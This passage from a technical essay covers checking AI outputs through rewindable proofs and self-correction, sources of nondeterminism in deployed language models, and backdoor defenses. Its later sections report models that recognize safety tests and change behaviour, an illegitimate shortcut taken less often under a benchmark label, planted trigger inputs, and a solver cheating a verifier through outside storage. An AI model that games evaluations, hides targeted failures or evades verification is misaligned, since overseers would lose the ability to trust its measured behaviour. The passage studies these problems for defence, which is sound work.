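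The code is necessary because the records of two different computations might differ in only one place, and a verifier that reads only a few positions would almost certainly miss the difference. The encodings of any two different records, however, differ in many places. A string can therefore be close to the encoding of only one record, so the solver can't switch to another in response to the verifier's queries.

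If the output is false, the verifier can go wrong in three ways. The test in the second step may pass a string that is not close to any valid record, with probability at most 1/12. The recovery in the third step may produce a wrong entry, also with probability at most 1/12. Finally, if the recorded answers are wrong for more than a fraction ε of the questions, the sample may miss all the wrong answers, with probability at most 1/6. The total probability of error is therefore at most 1/3. With ε = 1%, the sample has 180 questions.

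To reduce the error to 2⁻⁴⁰, the verifier runs the protocol 26 times, since 3⁻²⁶ is less than 2⁻⁴⁰. It restores the solver to its initial state before each run, uses new coin tosses, and accepts only if every run passes. If the verifier asks the solver 100 questions per run, it asks 2,600 in total. With two separate provers, it would need about 4,150 runs and about 419,000 questions. The difference matters even more if a person has to act as the oracle. At 180 judgments per run, that person would make 4,680 judgments over 26 runs, compared with 747,000 over 4,150 runs.

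Apart from logarithmic factors, the verifier's time in each run is proportional to n + m + 1/ε, where n and m are the input and output lengths. In the protocols by Chen and colleagues that hold against solvers with unlimited computing power, the verifier's time has an extra term that grows with the number of oracle questions and the depth of the computation. The honest solver's time is roughly proportional to the size of the computation.

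These figures leave out the work of reading the whole description of the computation. The verifier has to do this first, because changing a single operation could change the output. It can store what it needs from this reading and use it for every later input, so the method suits a fixed procedure that people apply many times.

### Recognizing digits from six pixels

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had used the same collection for an experiment on debate, in which the judge saw only a few pixels of each image. The oracle in the new test is based on a similar judge, a small classifier that sees six pixels and names a digit. The classifier is right for 59.4% of random selections of pixels. Given six pixels and a candidate digit, the oracle returns whether the classifier would choose that digit.

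The computation queries the oracle on many random selections from one image and outputs whether more than half of the answers are yes. If 208 of 256 answers are yes, at least 80 must change before the majority is lost, so the output can tolerate 79 wrong answers, or 31%. The researchers calculated this tolerance for all ten digits and used the lowest value.

They ran computations with between 256 (2⁸) and about 67 million (2²⁶) oracle questions. Their program reads enough positions to bring the error below 2⁻⁴⁰ in a single run, instead of repeating a weak test 26 times. It picks the smallest number t of oracle questions for which (1 − ε)ᵗ is at most 2⁻⁴¹. With ε = 0.31, t is 77, and in the experiment the median number of questions was between 74 and 80 at every size. For the largest computation, direct evaluation needed about 840,000 times as many oracle answers as the verifier did. With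 ε = 1%, the same rule would require 2,828 questions, regardless of the size of the computation.

| Oracle questions in the computation | Median questions by the verifier | Verifier's time, relative to direct evaluation | Solver's time, relative to direct evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 2¹⁶ | 76 | 46.2 | 117 |
| 2²² | 76 | 1.17 | 60.9 |
| 2²⁴ | 78 | 0.39 | 59.2 |
| 2²⁶ | 80 | 0.12 | 58.8 |

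The verifier became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million questions. This comparison understates the protocol's advantage, because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance and the oracle only had to look them up. If each answer took a hundredth of a second, direct evaluation of the largest computation would spend almost eight days on oracle answers, while the verifier would spend 0.8 seconds on them. The solver would still need all 67 million answers. The method moves most of the work from the verifier to the solver, whose own calculations take about 60 times as long as the lookups and the vote.

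The choice of task limits what one can conclude from these numbers. The researchers kept the first 50 test images for which the 256-question computation accepted the right digit with a robustness of at least 1/8. Less clear images would need more questions, and some might not be robust at all.

The verifier could also have done this task without a solver, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, by putting about as many random questions to the oracle itself and estimating the majority from the answers. If 81% of all the answers are yes, the majority of 115 random ones has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, but the experiment included no such computation.

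### Replacing commitments with restores

The second experiment, which has no oracle, measures how much a solver saves if the verifier restores it instead of asking for cryptographic commitments. Guan and colleagues started from Flock, a fast proof system for showing that many values of the hash function BLAKE3 were computed correctly. Flock is based on an interactive oracle proof. As in Micali's system, its prover commits to each string with a Merkle tree and sends the whole proof at once. The researchers kept the interactive oracle proof, removed the commitments, and had the verifier restore the prover before each reading.

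Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's. On the largest instance, it took 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8. There were three reasons for this:

- The prover no longer has to hash its strings.
- It can leave most of each string unfinished and complete only the parts the verifier asks for. A Merkle tree requires every entry.
- It can work with a lower security level and smaller numbers. Flock has to guard against a prover that keeps retrying in private, so it aims to make about 2¹²⁸ attempts necessary. A restored prover gets one attempt per run, in front of the verifier, and an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ is enough.

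The last of these gains does not come from restoring itself. A prover that sent Merkle roots in a live conversation would also get only one attempt, though its hash function would still have to resist a long search for collisions. The experiment measures the three effects together, so the speedup from restoring alone may be smaller than the total.

Anyone can also check one of Flock's proofs later without access to the machine that produced it, while a rewindable proof convinces only a verifier that controls the solver's machine or trusts whoever does.

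### What a restore has to cover

The solver in both experiments was an ordinary program that did the encoding and the arithmetic, so neither experiment measured the resources needed to restore a large AI model. The theory also leaves out the resources used to save and restore a state. In practice, each restore copies the model's state, and the verifier restores the model before every question. With the 26-run protocol and 100 questions per run, checking one output takes 2,600 restores.

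The guarantee also depends on restoring everything the solver can use as memory. Guan and colleagues state that soundness fails if a cheating solver can use outside storage that the verifier does not rewind. Storing one number is enough for the attack on self-correction. In the earlier example, the solver can write the first question, 45, to a file that stays unchanged even if the user restores the model perfectly. When the next question is 75, the solver reads the file, works out that the user wants f(30), and changes its answer as before.

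## Where a deployed AI system departs from a fixed function

A language model's weights are the numbers its developer sets during training. They normally stay the same while the model answers questions, so they hold no record of what a user asked a minute ago. For any piece of text, the weights determine a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

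A deployed AI system can depart from a fixed solver in several ways. Its input usually contains more than the user's latest question, the software may pick tokens at random, and the supplier can change the hardware or the weights.

### Conversation history and stored notes

In a chat, the model's input, called its context, includes the whole conversation so far, not only the newest message. If q₁ and a₁ are the first question and answer, the second answer is M(q₁, a₁, q₂), where M is the function that the weights define. When a user who wants f(30) asks about 45 and then 75 in one conversation, the context for the second question still contains 45, so the model can subtract it from 75 to get 30, as the adaptive solver did.

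Dependence on conversation history is harmful but easy to remove. If the user starts a new conversation for each question, the context contains only that question and whatever text the operator puts before it. That text must also stay the same. If the operator's software inserts the date, the model's answers can depend on the day they are asked for, even though its weights have not changed.

A chance error can also persist through a long conversation. Suppose a model judges 20 passages of a contract in one conversation and misreads a defined term in the first passage. The misreading stays in the context and may affect the other 19 verdicts. In 20 separate conversations, the model might misread the term more than once, but one misreading could not cause another.

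An AI agent may be able to write files, query a database or store facts about a user for later sessions, and starting a new conversation does not erase what it saved. These notes can make its answers depend on earlier exchanges, just as the conversation history does. The user may not notice, because the saved text reaches the model through a tool rather than the chat. A file that several copies of a model can edit also lets them communicate, even if they run in different buildings.

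Giving the model an empty workspace for each question solves this, as does restoring the files along with the model. A reference work that nobody can edit does no harm, because it is part of the function. But some agents have to act on the outside world, and restoring a snapshot doesn't undo actions such as sending an email.

### Sampling

The software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. If the software uses fresh random numbers for every question, sampling adds independent noise of the kind that self-correction tolerates, and the bound on the majority vote does not change.

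To get the same answer every time, the user can fix the seed, the starting value from which the software generates its random numbers. The model is then a fixed solver, but using one seed for all questions can make its errors coincide. Suppose each answer is a single token, yes or no, the model gives the right one a probability of 95% on every question, and the software picks the less likely answer whenever its random number is above 0.95. The first random number is the same for every question, so the answers are all right for 95% of seeds and all wrong for the other 5%, and a majority vote does not help.

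Computing the seed from the question, for example with a hash function, is safer. Each question then gets its own random numbers, and the same ones every time it is asked. The solver is still fixed, and its errors on different questions no longer coincide.

### Server load and rounding

Setting the temperature to 0 also removes the randomness, because the software then always picks the most likely token. In theory this makes the model a fixed function. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested whether it does in practice.

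For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, and generated 1,000 tokens each time at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

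The differences come from rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first addition, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

The rounding in one customer's answer depends on how many other customers are using the server. The server handles requests together, and its software splits sums differently depending on how many requests are in the group (the batch size). A common explanation instead attributes the variation to the graphics processor (GPU), which works on many parts of a sum at once and finishes them in an unpredictable order. But when Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last digit.

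A tiny rounding difference changes the output only when two tokens are almost equally likely. The model then continues from a different text, so the two answers can diverge further. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs also affect the output. The problem is worse in reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, and it can affect their accuracy.

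Thinking Machines rewrote three of the model's basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For the operation that combines information from all the earlier tokens, the usual software splits the work into as many pieces as will keep the processor busy. The new version fixes the size of the pieces instead, so it splits 1,000 entries into three pieces of 256 and a remainder of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

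The fix makes the model slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, the usual software produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds. The first version of the new software took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42.

Self-correction is fairly safe even when the system is not a fixed function. At temperature 0, one can think of the model as having a separate fixed table of answers for each batch size. The batch size depends on the load from other customers and not on the self-corrector's random number r, so each question is still uniformly random for whichever table answers it. If every table is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs, a round for a linear function fails with probability at most 2ε, even if the batch size changes between its two questions. But the user has to know that every table is this accurate, and a test that sends 1,800 questions at once may measure different tables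 from the one that answers a single question at night.

Methods that compare two answers have more trouble. Two of the 1,000 original texts, picked at random, would match word for word less than 8% of the time. Even if a verifier compared only the birthplaces, two honest copies would disagree with probability

2 × 0.992 × 0.008 ≈ 1.6%.

The two-prover method needed about 4,150 runs without a mismatch, so honest copies that disagree at this rate would almost certainly fail. The verifier would have to use the fixed software, or ask only questions on which the model's first choice is much more probable than its second.

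Rounding can also affect a restored model. Servers save the numbers they have computed for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In an example from Thinking Machines, the software works in blocks of 32 entries and has already saved 80 entries. It needs three blocks for these and two more for the next 48, but only four if it processes all 128 together. The different grouping changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding, so a model restored from a snapshot may give a different answer from one that rereads the same conversation from the start.

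### Model updates

A supplier can replace a model's weights without changing the product's name. The answer to a question can then depend on when it is asked, which is harmful because every answer after the change comes from a new function.

Self-correction of a linear function still works after a model update if the new model is also accurate enough. But if the error rate rises from 5% to 30%, a round may fail with probability 60%, and running more rounds no longer helps.

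A user who runs the model on their own computers can keep the old weights and compare their hash with the one recorded during testing. They should also keep the same hardware and software, since the same weights can give different answers on a different GPU. A customer of a cloud service may have to rely on the supplier's promise to keep a version available.

Removing the rounding differences makes updates easier to notice. The customer can record the model's answers to some questions at temperature 0 and ask them again later. If an update changes the answers to 1% of questions, a random sample of 500 will include at least one changed answer with probability above 99%. Without the fix, a changed answer might be due to a busier server rather than an update.

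### A fixed function can recognize a test

Suppose a user removes all these sources of variation, so that the weights and the seed never change, the software always adds numbers in the same order, and every question starts a new conversation with no stored notes. The model then meets the definition of a fixed solver exactly. But its input is the whole context, so the same question in two different contexts is two different inputs.

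Suppose each input consists of a word and a number x from 0 to 100. The model answers 7x mod 101 when the word is "exam" and 7x + 1 mod 101 when it is "invoice", so it is a fixed table with 202 entries. A user who tests it only on "exam" inputs measures an error rate of zero, then gets a wrong answer to every "invoice" question. Running the linearity test with the word "invoice" would have exposed the error on the first trial, because the answers for x and y sum to 7(x + y) + 2 mod 101, while the answer for x + y is 7(x + y) + 1 mod 101.

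A fixed function may treat tests and real questions as differently as it likes, provided something in the context distinguishes them.

This is consistent with Blum and Kannan's theorem. A program checker catches a wrong answer from any function, including one that recognizes the checker's questions. But it checks only the answer to the exact input it submits. If the user asked "invoice 30" and the checker examines "exam 30", its verdict applies to a different input.

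Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's self-tester avoids the problem in another way. Its questions and the self-corrector's are each uniformly random numbers, so a single question doesn't show whether it is for testing or real use. Tests of language models rarely have this property, because testers write the test questions and customers write the real ones, and the two may differ in style, subject and level of detail.

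Models often detect such differences. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, defines evaluation awareness as a system's ability to recognize that it is being tested, and evaluation invariance as the extent to which it behaves the same whether or not it believes this. The post discusses Anthropic's figures from an automated audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, a judge found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

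Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the lab Neo Research found evaluation awareness in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

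In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news article about the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

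A model may consider whether it is in a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a small experiment on whether behavior changes when the model is told it is in a test. The only change was a line added at the start of the context, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The task offered an illegitimate shortcut, which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 took in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

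*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in real use. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in models that often stated the evaluation's purpose incorrectly.

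So a model that recognizes a test can look better or worse than it is. In either case, the user has measured the error rate on one part of the table but needs it for another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness in Anthropic's models may be more common than the company believes, and that harmful behavior confined to certain contexts may be more dangerous and harder to find than the company expects.

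A fixed model gives the tester one advantage, because it must answer an exact copy of a real request the same way as the original, however good it is at recognizing tests. A company could save the full contexts of past requests, wait until people have established the right answers, and replay the requests as tests. If the company picks the requests at random, it gets a fair estimate of the error rate on past use. But the estimate may not apply to new requests, and a random sample can easily miss a rare kind of request on which the model always fails.

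### Removing planted errors from a fixed model

Somebody may have put such rare failures into the model on purpose. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on particular inputs, called triggers. AISI notes that a backdoor may be impossible to detect before the model receives a trigger.

For some functions, a user can remove the effect of a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this with self-correction, which works because the user never has to trust the model's answer to the input they care about.

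Suppose a model is meant to compute 7x modulo 1,000,003, and an attacker has planted wrong answers on 100 trigger inputs. The error rate is about one in 10,000, so 1,000 random tests would miss all the triggers about 90% of the time. A user who directly asks the model about a trigger input gets the attacker's answer every time.

The self-corrector instead queries the values at x + r and r. At most 200 of the 1,000,003 possible values of r make either query a trigger, so a round fails with probability at most about 0.02%. With three rounds, the majority value can be wrong only if at least two rounds fail, which has a probability of at most about one in eight million.

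The attacker may know x and the user's whole method when choosing the 100 triggers, but this knowledge does not help, because the attacker has to choose them before the user picks r. The argument again requires a model that keeps no memory of the first question when it answers the second.

A round fails with probability at most 2ε for a linear function and (d + 1)ε for a polynomial of degree d, the same bounds as for accidental errors. With ε = 1/10,000 and d = 10, the bound is 0.11%.

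Many machine learning models take real numbers as inputs, which makes the method less exact. There is no uniform distribution over all real numbers, so the user has to pick r from a limited range, say between −L and L. The input x + r then falls outside this range with probability |x|/(2L), if |x| is less than 2L. If the model is wrong on a fraction ε of the range, a round for a linear function fails with probability at most

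2ε + |x|/(2L).

With x = 1 and L = 100, the second term is 0.5%. A larger L reduces it, but then the model has to be accurate on inputs much further from those users care about.

The method requires the user to know what kind of function the correct answers follow, though it can treat the model as a black box. For the simplest functions, a user who knows this may not need the model. For example, a user who knows that f is linear on the whole numbers modulo m can find the multiplier from one reliable value, f(1) = 7, and compute every other value directly.

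AISI lists a more general version of this difficulty as a central open problem, asking whether there is a natural class of functions that people can efficiently defend against backdoors but cannot efficiently learn. A class is PAC learnable (short for "probably approximately correct") if an efficient algorithm can use random examples with correct answers to find, with high probability, a function that is right on nearly all inputs. The question excludes learnable classes because a user with clean examples can train a new model and discard the suspicious one.

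### Questions that nobody knows how to disguise

Self-correction also requires a random self-reduction, and none is known for open questions in ordinary language. Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a patient with a certain illness can safely take two drugs together. To use self-correction, the doctor would have to turn this into several questions, each of which looks like a random draw from some fixed collection, and would need a rule for combining their answers into the answer about this patient. For f(30), addition produces the questions and subtraction combines the answers, but nobody knows an equivalent for the doctor's question.

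Rewording the question is a poor substitute. If an attacker's trigger is an exact phrase, a different wording will avoid it. But suppose the model gives dangerous advice about one pair of drugs, which comes up in one medical question out of 10,000. Any rewording that still asks what the doctor wants to know will mention those drugs in some form, so the doctor could ask in 21 different ways, each in a new conversation, and get the same wrong answer every time.

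Breaking the question into parts has a similar weakness. The doctor might ask separately how the body absorbs each drug and how each affects the heart. These questions may be easier to check, but they are still about the same two drugs, and a model that is rarely wrong overall can still get all of them wrong.

A low error rate is much less reassuring for a deployed AI system than for a linear function. A fixed model that is wrong on one question in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of passing 10,000 random tests. If it then answers a million questions drawn in the same way, about 100 answers will be wrong. Most of these errors may do little damage if they are scattered at random, but a model with the same error rate could make all of its errors on the questions that matter most.

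UK AISI's alignment team raised this problem in 2025 when explaining its research plans. The team hopes to prove "asymptotic guarantees", which show that a training process with enough resources produces a system with some desired property, such as honesty. It expects guarantees based on learning theory to allow a small fraction ε of failures. Standard theory treats these failures as random draws from the data, but the team warns that in the worst case, a sufficiently advanced model could strategically control them.

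Such a model needs no memory, because a fixed function can contain a rule for which questions to answer wrongly. Asking random questions makes that rule useless when the task is to compute a linear function, but the rule still works for the doctor's question.

This threatens two claims that the team's outline of a safety argument for debate depends on: that the system will behave in deployment much as it did in training, and that being right most of the time is enough for safety. The team suggests averaging over many outputs, so that no single answer decides anything. This may suit a research program that draws on thousands of small judgments, but it does not suit a decision that depends on one answer. The team says that high-stakes uses need more robust methods.

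Robust computations offer a partial alternative, because their output stays the same whichever small fraction of the answers is wrong. They don't need a random self-reduction, since this holds even if an opponent chooses where the errors fall. But AISI expects most practical computations to have at least one step where a single mistake ruins the result. For example, if a model begins by restating a vague task in more detail and gets it wrong, all the later work may be correct and still answer the wrong question.

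In other areas of theory, threshold theorems show how to build reliable computations from unreliable parts, as error correction does for computers. AISI asks whether researchers can prove similar theorems for arguments in natural language. It also suggests they may not have to protect every step equally, because it expects deliberate mistakes to do more damage than accidental ones. A protocol that prevented only the deliberate mistakes might work with a weaker form of robustness, but nobody has yet made that idea precise.
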